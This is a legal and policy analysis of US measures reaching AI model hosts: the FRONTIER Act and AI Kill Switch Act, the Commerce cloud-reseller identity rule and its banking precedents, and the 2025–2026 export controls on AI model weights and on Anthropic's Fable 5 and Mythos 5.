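The bill takes this phrase from Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d)(2), which determines whom a court's injunction binds. The rule covers the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and others "in active concert or participation" with them, provided they have actual notice. Courts usually presume that when Congress borrows a legal phrase it also adopts the phrase's established meaning, so they would probably follow the case law on injunctions here.

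Judge Learned Hand gave the classic statement of the limit in Alemite v. Staff (1930). A patent owner had won an injunction against an infringer, whose former employee then infringed the same patent in his own business. The trial court held the former employee in contempt, and the appeals court reversed. Hand wrote that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". It can punish an outsider only if the outsider helps the enjoined party break the order or the law treats the two as the same party. The patent owner had to sue the former employee separately.

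Regal Knitwear v. NLRB (1945) is especially relevant to the bill because it involved an order from a federal agency. The National Labor Relations Board had issued an order against a company and its "successors and assigns", and the company objected to those words. The Supreme Court let the words stand but read them in line with Rule 65. A successor might be liable if it helped the company evade the order, depending on the real relationship between them. The order could not be used to punish people who acted independently and whose rights no tribunal had ruled on.

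Two later cases applied the rule to online services. In Blockowicz v. Williams (2010), a family won an injunction against people who had posted defamatory statements about them, and the website's operator refused to take the statements down. The appeals court held that the operator did not act in concert with the posters merely by leaving the posts up. In Arista Records v. Tkach (2015), a New York federal court held that an order against the operators of a pirate music service also bound Cloudflare, whose network had continued to help users reach the site while the operators were breaking the order.

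Whether the order binds a host therefore depends largely on what the developer does after it is issued. A host that takes updates from a defiant developer and shares revenue with it resembles Cloudflare. But if the developer complies at once, revokes the licence and ends all support, a host that keeps running its existing copy is not helping the developer break the order. The host is acting on its own account, like the former employee in Alemite, and the order probably does not bind it. The same reasoning applies to an unrelated company that downloaded open weights before the suspension.

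The government could reply that the bill leaves out the word "active", which might allow a slightly wider reading, and that a host that answers new requests all day does more than a website that leaves old posts up. It could also cite United States v. Hall (1972), in which an appeals court upheld the contempt conviction of an outsider who knowingly entered a school campus against a court's order. The court had issued the order to protect its desegregation judgment, and it treated his conduct as a threat to that judgment. The analogy is weak because a commerce department order does not protect a court judgment.

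Congress could close the gap with wording that forbids anyone with notice of an order from running the suspended model. Hand's limit would not prevent this, because it applied to courts, which cannot make general laws as Congress can. Congress would, however, need to give independent hosts a fair chance to contest the order.

The secretary might already be able to issue an order directly to some hosts. Section 8 refers to a frontier developer's deployment of "a frontier model" and does not require that the developer trained that model. A cloud company that has trained one frontier model could therefore receive an order about another company's model on its servers, though a host that has trained no models could not.

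### A foreign host that already holds the weights

The foreign host in the running example has further defences. Courts presume that American statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In EEOC v. Arabian American Oil (1991), the Supreme Court held that a broad definition of commerce, including commerce with places outside a state, was not clear enough. The government could respond that it is punishing help given to an American developer, but that argument fails if the developer has already cut the host off. The government would also need to show that the Washington court has jurisdiction over the host, and then find assets it can collect from.

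An order would therefore affect the foreign host mainly through the developer, which would have to stop supplying it. The secretary must also describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, which could include revoking the host's licence. But a working copy on the host's own unconnected servers would keep running.

### Limits on other federal restrictions

Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a developer's work with a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. A restriction that rests wholly or substantially on that ground but does not follow section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. The clause also covers actions that have the effect of limiting deployment, so an agency probably could not avoid it by ordering a cloud company, rather than the developer, to stop running the model.

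An agency could avoid the clause by relying on a different danger. Officials who fear that a foreign army will benefit from a model, or who see a serious risk that is not yet present or impending, could still use export controls. If the bill had been in force in June 2026, the legality of the order requiring export licences for two Anthropic models might have depended on the government's reasons for it.

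### What states could still require of hosts

Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, set rules for their own use of AI, and regulate "deployers" and users.

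The bill does not define "deployer", but the word most naturally includes a host that only runs other companies' models. A state could therefore require every host that serves its residents to keep filters on, store logs and report incidents, even after losing the power to demand incident reports from developers.

A state law governing which hosts a developer may supply might also survive section 9, because the choice of partners is not one of the three areas. It would still face the constitutional objections to a state ban. A law that made developers disclose their hosts as part of managing catastrophic risk would be more vulnerable under section 9, because the first area includes information about a model's deployment.

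A host that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model could escape both the federal duties and new state duties in the three areas. Section 9 shields any company that "trains" a model, however small, from those state duties, while the federal duties apply only to frontier developers. The host could claim the shield as a developer but deny that it is a frontier developer.

Rep. Obernolte's office defended the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. ARI, an advocacy group led by former congressman Brad Carson, objected that the state rules would stop applying immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. It also criticized the lack of an expiry date and warned that loose drafting could endanger state laws on harms to patients and consumers.

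### The AI Kill Switch Act

Another House bill could bind a large host even if the host has no connection with a defiant developer. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), coverage depends on who operates a system and earns money from it, although the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as imposing a duty on developers.

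| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive an order | A company that has trained a frontier model | A company that operates a costly AI system, offers access to it and earns at least $500 million a year from it |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has happened, such as loss of control, or unintended behaviour that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in losses |
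| Others who must obey | Affiliates, successors, assigns and knowing helpers | None |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

A system meets the cost test if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A cloud marketplace that has never trained a model could meet all the tests, and would then need the technical ability to cut off users and shut the system down. If it ignored a shutdown order for five days, it could owe $100 million.

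Smaller hosts would not be covered, including the foreign host in the running example, unless it earned $500 million a year from the model. A reseller that only sells accounts does not operate the system, and neither does a developer that publishes weights and runs no service. But the secretary of homeland security would have to update the definitions every year, and would consider how companies make their weights available.

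If Congress passed both bills as written, they would partly conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, other emergency powers over the same risk have no effect unless they expressly refer to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. Homeland Security could still act on incidents too small to involve a catastrophic risk.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

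On November 19 Trahan released a new section-by-section summary that replaces the July clause on state laws with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State laws more protective than the federal act would survive. She had not released the full text by November 29. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Neither outlet reported any new duties for hosts.

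A floor would give states more control over developers' dealings with hosts. For example, a state could probably require developers to name their hosts, because the July bill does not require this. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises.

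Industry and privacy groups want different things from a federal law. At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, asked for a harmonized national approach, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

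Even if every Senate Democrat supported Trahan's version, it would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. It would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The White House asked in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a law that let stricter state rules survive would not provide one.

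## The proposed US rule on foreign cloud resellers, and the banking rules that resemble it

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would let American cloud companies supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller checked its customers' identities. A company would have to drop a reseller that refused. The rule appears to have remained a proposal, so no company has these duties. But it shows how a government might regulate a foreign intermediary through its American supplier, and much of its design comes from banking law, where similar rules have operated since 2001.

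### Which companies the rule would cover

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) concerns infrastructure as a service, meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. Any American person or company that offers such a service, including a reseller, is a US provider. A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account to supply the service to someone else.

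Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies do not count as US providers. If a subsidiary resells its parent's servers, it probably counts as a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to supervise it. If it sells capacity from its own data centres, there may be no US provider responsible for it, even though an American company owns it.

The foreign host in the running example runs a model on its own servers, so the rule would not affect it. If it moved the model to rented American servers, the American provider would have to verify the host's identity, but probably not the identities of the model's users. The host is not clearly reselling infrastructure, because it sells access to one ready-made model and its customers cannot run their own software. A regulator could still argue that the host is a reseller, because the definition includes anyone who passes on the service "in part".

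### One reseller, from first sale to cut-off

Suppose a Malaysian company rents servers from an American provider and sells the capacity to local businesses. Before the first sale, the provider must tell the Department about the reseller and describe its customer identification program, a written procedure for finding out who each customer is.

The reseller must first work out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are American. If they are, the rule does not apply to that account. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25 per cent of the customer or has substantial control over it. For foreign customers and owners, the reseller must collect names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses they use. It must verify their identities before it opens the account and keep the records for at least two years after the account closes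 or the customer last uses it.

The American provider collects this program from the reseller, certifies it to the Department every year and supplies a copy within ten days of a request. The Department deals only with the provider. It can inspect the reseller's program, but it sends any complaint about the program to the provider.

Suppose that on June 1 the provider receives evidence that the reseller has stopped checking identities. The provider must take steps to close the account and report any malicious activity it found. According to the Department's introduction to the rule, it must also end the relationship within 30 days, by July 1. Under the rule's own text, which is more lenient, the 30-day limit applies if the provider knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of misuse. A provider that learned on June 20 that nothing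 had changed could argue that it had until July 20.

A provider that keeps dealing with a non-compliant reseller risks a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) concluded that enforcement against foreign resellers "rests squarely" with the provider. That would normally be the case, but the penalty clause also covers anyone who knowingly causes a violation. The Treasury has used similar language in sanctions law against foreign companies. In 2017 a Singapore group paid about $12 million to settle claims that it had caused banks to process forbidden payments connected with Iran. A reseller that lied to its American provider might face a similar claim if it had assets that US authorities could reach.

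The duty becomes harder to enforce further along the chain. If the Malaysian company sells capacity to a second reseller, the Malaysian company must identify that reseller, but the American provider has no contract with the second reseller and may not know it exists. The definition of a foreign reseller is broad enough to include the second company, but the rule does not explain how the provider could make that company comply.

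Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, for themselves or for a particular reseller. They would have to show that a program to detect and stop abuse was already in place. The Department would also consider whether they cooperated with law enforcement and shared threat information with other companies. A careful reseller could therefore be exempted, but only if its provider applied.

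### Reports on large training runs

A second set of duties concerns foreign persons who use American computing power to train large AI models. The rule would cover models that could help with malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities or automating attacks. The Department would set the technical conditions later, possibly including a threshold for computing power. Even an exempt provider would have to report.

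If the Malaysian reseller's customer signs a contract for such a training run on March 1, the reseller must report it to the provider by March 16, and the provider must file with the Department by March 31. The report identifies the customer and gives the estimated number of computing operations, the dates and the type of chip. It must also describe any security breaches in the previous four years that exposed weights or source code, and how the customer protects the model weights.

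If the reseller learns of the run late, the provider's deadline can pass before the reseller's report is due. A reseller that finds out on April 10 has until April 25 to report, but the provider's deadline, which depends on the date of the transaction, passed on March 31. The Department would presumably not punish a provider for missing a deadline it could not have met, but the text does not protect the provider.

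If a reseller fails to report, the provider must first warn it by describing the alleged violation and asking for written proof of compliance. If later evidence shows that the problem continues, the provider must suspend service until it receives adequate assurances. The rule sets no deadline for this suspension.

"Training" means any process by which a model learns from data, so fine-tuning could count if the model met the technical conditions. Running a finished model does not count as training, so a foreign company could rent thousands of American chips to serve a frontier model to the public without triggering a report.

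### Special measures against a country or a company

The rule would also let the secretary of commerce forbid US providers to open or keep accounts for foreign resellers and customers, or set conditions on those accounts. These restrictions could apply to a foreign person with a pattern of obtaining or reselling American cloud services for malicious use, or to a whole country if a significant number of people there do so.

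Under the country measure, the Malaysian reseller could lose its account because of what other resellers in Malaysia had done. Before choosing a measure, the secretary must consider its effect on legitimate business and whether it would put American providers at a serious competitive disadvantage. But the rule gives the reseller no right to a hearing or to see the evidence before the secretary decides.

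A measure lasts up to 365 days and can be renewed. The text of the proposed rule gives providers at least 180 days before they have to act, so a one-year measure would bind them for at most 185 days. In the introduction, however, the Department writes that determinations take effect 30 days after publication. The longer period gives honest customers time to move their data, but it also gives attackers half a year to find other servers.

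### The emergency power behind the rule

*Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021) relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. IEEPA lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The order extended an emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015, and directed the Commerce Department to write rules on identity checks and special measures.

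President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added the duties passed on to foreign resellers and the reports on training runs. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) reported that the order relied on the same statute and emergency. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which removed the instruction for both additions but did not itself withdraw the proposed rule.

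The earlier order, Order 13984, still provides a basis for identity checks by US providers and for special measures. A 2025 order amended the underlying emergency order without ending it, as Quarles' *Trump Reverses Key Biden-Era Cyber Directives* describes. The Department could perhaps defend the reseller duty under Order 13984 too, because that order calls for identity checks on foreign "sub-lessees" of cloud services, and the proposal's formal list of authorities cites it and not Biden's order. Training reports would be harder to justify this way, because Order 13984 has no instruction to require them.

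Public trackers show no final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed the rule as proposed in text collected in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers* lists the close of public comments on April 29, 2024 as the latest event. To finish the rule now, the Department would have to explain which parts survive the revocation, and it might need to ask for comments again.

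### Why IEEPA fits computing power better than models

IEEPA does not let the president regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and artworks, and it makes an exception for some items under export controls. The limit matters little for most rented computing power, because the government can argue that it is regulating a service rather than what customers publish with it. That argument would be weaker if a special measure closed the account of a foreign news site.

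The 2020 dispute over TikTok shows how the limit could affect a partner restriction. The Department had used IEEPA to forbid American companies to distribute the video app or supply it with hosting and other technical services. In TikTok v. Trump, a federal court in Washington blocked the restrictions because the government was probably regulating the exchange of informational materials indirectly, even though the bans applied to business transactions. A court in Pennsylvania reached a similar result in Marland v. Trump, a case brought by TikTok creators.

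A developer could cite those cases against an IEEPA order that barred it from licensing a model to a foreign host, arguing that model weights are information in digital form. The government would answer that weights work more like a machine than a book, and courts have not settled the question. The Treasury's sanctions regulations define the exemption narrowly, excluding material not yet complete at the time of the transaction and software subject to export controls. Under those regulations, finished, published weights have a better claim to protection than a service that generates each answer on request.

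### What the commenters objected to

The Department received 21 comments on an advance notice in 2021, and most commenters who discussed cost expected the rules to burden providers. In response, the Department's 2024 proposal would let each company design a program suited to its size and risks. The Department estimated annual costs of between about $270,000 and $172 million, a wide range because it did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The higher count includes every American telecommunications reseller, whether or not it sells cloud services.

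These estimates exclude costs to foreign resellers. The Department could not estimate how many exist, and it assumed that all of them would comply. It therefore included no costs from resellers losing their accounts or from providers dropping foreign resellers because of the added burden.

Commenters asked how the checks would fit with European and Californian data-protection law. The Department answered that the information was either not protected by those laws or exempt from them. That answer is brief for a rule that would require a foreign company to collect its customers' personal data and make some of it available to an American company and, in training reports, to the US government. The Department also dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers because it considered this unduly burdensome.

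Some commenters expected fear of special measures to drive foreign customers to non-American providers. The Department responded by requiring the secretary to weigh competitive harm before imposing any such measure. Others thought skilled attackers would evade identity checks, for example with stolen documents. The Department reported this objection but did not answer it directly. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the rule's goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but considered the proposed measures ineffective.

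It is also doubtful that providers can police their resellers. An American provider can see heavy use of the Malaysian company's account but may not know which of the company's customers is responsible or what software they are running. The Department acknowledged part of this problem when it asked for comments on how hard it is to investigate resellers and end their contracts. The rule reduces the burden somewhat by requiring providers to make only "reasonable efforts" to get resellers to report training runs. But a provider cannot safely ignore warning signs, because the rule's definition of knowledge includes deliberately avoiding the facts.

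The Department accepted these difficulties mainly because attackers rent American servers for short periods, often through foreign resellers that may not record their customers' identities. By the time investigators obtain a court order, the attacker has moved on, and the American provider has only the reseller's name. The Department also refused to exempt small companies, reasoning that attackers would use whichever company did not check identities.

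### Correspondent accounts and the banking model

SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers* noted in 2021 that finance already had similar "know your customer" rules. The closest parallel is the law on correspondent accounts, which are accounts that one bank holds at another to make payments for its own customers.

Like the American cloud provider, an American bank that handles payments for a foreign bank depends on a foreign company to know who the customer is. If a Tanzanian importer owes an American manufacturer $50,000, the importer's bank takes the equivalent in shillings from the importer's account. It then tells its correspondent bank in New York, where it holds a dollar account, to send $50,000 from that account to the manufacturer's bank. The New York bank handles the payment but has never met the importer.

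Congress addressed this problem in section 313 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The section forbids US banks and securities brokers to keep correspondent accounts for foreign shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country. A physical presence requires a fixed address, staff, records and inspection by the authority that licensed the bank. Shell banks are exempt if they are supervised and affiliated with a bank that has a physical presence. US banks must also take reasonable steps to ensure that other foreign banks do not pass services on to shell banks. US banks usually meet this requirement by obtaining a certificate from each foreign bank every three years.

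Section 311 is more selective. The Treasury, through its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), may find that a foreign country, bank, type of account or class of transactions is "of primary money laundering concern". It can then choose among five measures. Four require US banks to collect information or keep records, and the fifth prohibits correspondent accounts or sets conditions on them. The Commerce Department's proposal closely follows this model and even has a heading about persons "of primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern".

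| | Proposed cloud measures | Section 311 account ban | Section 313 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A foreign person, or everyone in a country | A foreign bank, country, account type or class of transactions | All shell banks without a regulated affiliate |
| Procedure | Written determination by the secretary | Finding and regulation | None; the statute imposes the ban |
| Who must act | US cloud providers | US banks and brokers | US banks and brokers |
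| Duration | Up to 365 days, renewable | Until the Treasury repeals the regulation | Permanent |

### FBME Bank and the limits of a court victory

FBME Bank had its headquarters in Tanzania but did most of its business in Cyprus. In July 2014 FinCEN announced a finding that the bank was of primary money laundering concern and proposed to ban its US correspondent accounts. Within days the Cypriot central bank took control of FBME's operations in Cyprus. FinCEN issued a final rule a year later, and the bank sued in Washington.

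In FBME Bank v. Lew (2015), the court suspended the ban the day before it was to take effect. It found that FinCEN had probably broken the law by withholding unclassified evidence the bank needed to respond, and had probably failed to properly consider milder options, such as allowing accounts with conditions. The agency reopened the matter, released more evidence and issued a second rule in 2016. The court sent that rule back too, because FinCEN had not adequately answered the bank's criticism of its statistics on suspicious transactions. After the agency gave further explanation, the court upheld the ban in April 2017.

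The bank had delayed the ban by more than a year and a half, but it did not survive. Cyprus revoked its branch's licence in 2015, and Tanzania closed the bank in May 2017. In another section 311 case, the proposal alone did damage quickly. FinCEN proposed a ban on ABLV, a Latvian bank, in February 2018. Depositors withdrew about €600 million within days, and the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail less than two weeks after the announcement.

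A cloud reseller's customers would be less likely to panic than a bank's, because they risk losing a service, not their savings. But business customers would still have good reason to leave once the secretary named the reseller. There is therefore a strong case for a hearing before publication, but the Commerce proposal does not provide one. A reseller could sue afterwards and rely on FBME's reasoning, though the government would argue that emergency measures deserve more deference than ordinary regulations.

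### Do banks drop whole groups of customers?

Partner restrictions can also affect companies that no regulator has accused of anything. A bank that earns little from a group of customers may close all their accounts to avoid the cost of checking each one. Regulators call this de-risking. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California closed the accounts of many of the American companies that sent money to Somalia, after its regulator ordered it to improve its controls. Somali families in the United States then had fewer ways to send money to relatives, even if their own transfer company had done nothing wrong.

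The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report. It estimated that 80 per cent had limited or refused accounts for customers in high-risk categories because those customers drew closer regulatory attention. This is fairly direct evidence that supervision changes whom banks serve, although the survey covered one region and relied on banks' own explanations.

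The international figures are larger but harder to interpret. Rice, von Peter and Boar's *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (2020) used payment-network data to show that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20 per cent between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew. Countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance lost more of these banks than others. In a 2015 World Bank survey, three-quarters of large international banks reported a decline in their correspondent relationships.

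The timing alone cannot show that sections 311 and 313 caused the decline. Both had already been law for ten years in 2011, when the data begin, and the Treasury has used section 311 against only a few dozen targets. During the decline, banks also faced large fines for sanctions violations, higher capital requirements and low profits on small accounts. The Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking named profitability as the main factor, though compliance costs help make small accounts unprofitable.

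Public warnings about a country seem to reduce business with it even without a ban on accounts. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) studied countries that the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, had listed for weak money-laundering controls. Listing was associated with a fall of up to 10 per cent in the number of payments a country received from abroad. A determination against a whole country under the cloud rule might have a similar effect.

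American cloud providers could respond as banks have, by dropping the customers that are not worth the compliance work. A provider that must educate each reseller, certify its procedures and accept liability for its failures may keep a large reseller in Singapore and drop several small ones in East Africa. The Department described the market as dominated by four large providers, so their decisions would affect many customers. Those customers would have more alternatives than a bank that loses its dollar account, because they can rent servers from Chinese or European companies. Wrongly cutting off an honest customer would therefore do less harm, but the threat of losing access would also be weaker against dishonest customers. Later US export controls on AI chips deal more directly with computing power abroad.

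Section 313 is the closest precedent for a ban on licensing models to uncovered hosts, because its test is whether anyone supervises the foreign partner. It was practical because almost every country already licensed and inspected banks, so a legitimate bank could usually meet the test. Few countries license companies that run AI models, so a similar ban today would exclude most careful hosts along with the reckless ones, unless the law let hosts qualify another way, such as through independent audits or a supervised parent company.

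## Export licences for AI models: the 2025 rule and the 2026 letters to Anthropic

A licensing rule lets officials judge each foreign partner separately, so a careful host can keep its access to models even if others in its country are careless. The United States has twice tried to license exports of AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a licensing rule for the weights of the most advanced models, but never enforced it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic by letter to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, and it lifted the order 18 days later.

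### Model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, issued its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" on January 13, 2025. The rule added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items, covering the weights of closed models, which the public cannot download, if they were trained with 10^26 or more operations. National Law Review notes that the count included later training, so fine-tuning could take a model over the threshold.

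In the running example, the developer would have needed a licence to deliver its weights to the foreign host, and the outcome would have depended largely on the host's location. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) says transfers to a limited group of allied destinations were exempt. The rule's most favoured group had 18 members, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. National Law Review instead says that transfers to allies required a licence, with a presumption of approval. Both report a presumption of denial everywhere else. On either account, a host in Munich could expect to receive the weights, but one in São Paulo could not, even if it had better safeguards.

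A host that received the weights would have needed its own licence to pass them to another company, because the control still applied to them. But the rule did not govern how the host treated its customers. A leaked draft from December 2024 required the receiving data centre to meet strict security standards with yearly outside audits, according to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know*. Those standards protect the weights from theft but do not stop a paying customer from misusing the model. Under BIS's usual reading of export law, the reseller and its customers would have needed no licence, since they never receive the weights.

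BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls, even if the developer's staff and data centre were all foreign. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett give the example of a Chinese company that needs an American licence to transfer its own model to another Chinese company inside China. BIS could hardly have policed that transfer, though a European developer with American customers or offices would have had more reason to comply.

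BIS saw a substantial risk that model weights would go abroad if an American cloud company trained an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and handed over the weights. The cloud company could then also be liable for aiding a violation.

The rule left out open-weight models. According to the leaked draft, the best of them were less powerful than the best closed models, and the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. A developer could therefore have published its weights without a licence but would have needed one to sell them to a company in Brazil.

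### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement. The notice did not appear until November 2026.

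The rule's text therefore stayed in the regulations. A developer that sent controlled weights to Brazil without a licence in early 2026 would have broken a published rule, protected only by a press release saying that BIS would not enforce it. According to National Law Review, the Government Accountability Office concluded in May 2026 that this announcement was itself a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress.

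The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the 2025 rule on November 19, 2026. This removed both 4E091 and the claim over weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule restricts advanced chips and the computing power they supply but does not replace the control on weights. A developer that licenses private weights to a foreign host is probably subject again to the general export rules, which mainly require licences for embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and certain military uses.

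### The letters of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before release. The law firm HSF Kramer, writing on Mondaq (2026), notes that the order explicitly states that it creates no mandatory licensing. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

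At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular exporter that it needs a licence for specified transactions. Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users worldwide.

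The order also caused problems for companies that had built the models into their own software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that an internal tool could break the rules by passing a foreign employee's request to a controlled model, even if that employee never logged in to Anthropic's service.

The complaint that led to the order reportedly came from Amazon, which is both a host for Anthropic and an investor in it. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 18 House members from both parties asked the administration to explain the order and say whether other developers should expect the same. Duncan (2026) reported that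 the government had given no official explanation.

A second letter, on June 26, let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, but did not address Fable 5. For those four days the government in effect chose which companies Anthropic could supply with its strongest model. OpenAI, under similar pressure, released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

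Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reported that Anthropic had by then tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reported that Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services before it reached customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In July, National Law Review described Mythos 5 as still limited to approved American institutions, although the export controls on it had ended. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on users' nationality, which might let it obey a future order without cutting off Americans.

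| | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter of June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needed a licence | Transferring closed weights | Giving a foreign person either model, even remotely |
| Models covered | Those trained with 10^26 operations or more | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Allied countries | Exempt, or approval likely | No exemption |
| Developer's foreign staff | Exemption for permanent regular employees | Licence needed |
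| Text | Published | Unpublished |
| Practical effect | BIS never enforced it | Worldwide shutdown |

### The security case and Anthropic's answer

The government feared that researchers had found a way to unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. A foreign intelligence service could use those abilities against American networks. The model had been public for three days, and an ordinary rule would have taken months. Secrecy may also have been justified, because an order that described the bypass might have helped attackers use it.

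Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the bypass in the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. The company, government bodies and outside testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could release almost no new models. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge who was right.

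Even if the danger was serious, nationality was a poor test of who posed it. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the letter did not bar Anthropic from serving him. A Canadian employee of an American company lost access without any finding that she posed a risk. The government's best answer is that intelligence services can open accounts through front companies in friendly countries, so an exemption for allies would have left an obvious gap.

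### Two legal grounds

Commerce cited two sources of authority, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq (2026). The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. The section expressly allows interim controls, including by telling a person that a licence is required, so a letter to one company is not improper in itself.

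But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public comment. Commerce could argue that "interim" controls are useful only if it can impose them before the process ends. A challenger would answer that the power covers only technology already identified, a reading closer to the text. Commerce asked the public in 2018 whether AI should count as an emerging technology, but such a broad request is weak support for an order about two particular models.

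The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, suits a private letter better because it requires no earlier finding or comment period. It lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but knows of no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person regardless of country or use.

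The text gives the government some latitude, because an item can reach Chinese intelligence through a buyer in any country. Still, "specific exports" is an odd way to describe everything a company supplies to foreigners. Neither ground depends on IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the cloud proposal, so IEEPA's exemption for informational materials does not help a developer.

Both grounds apply mainly to the exporter. An "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it, but a separate export rule forbids anyone to deal in an item while knowing that its export broke the regulations. A foreign host that knew a developer had supplied weights in breach of a letter could therefore be liable itself. A host that lawfully received its copy before the letter was issued could probably keep running it, though the letter would restrict future supply.

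### Is remote access an export?

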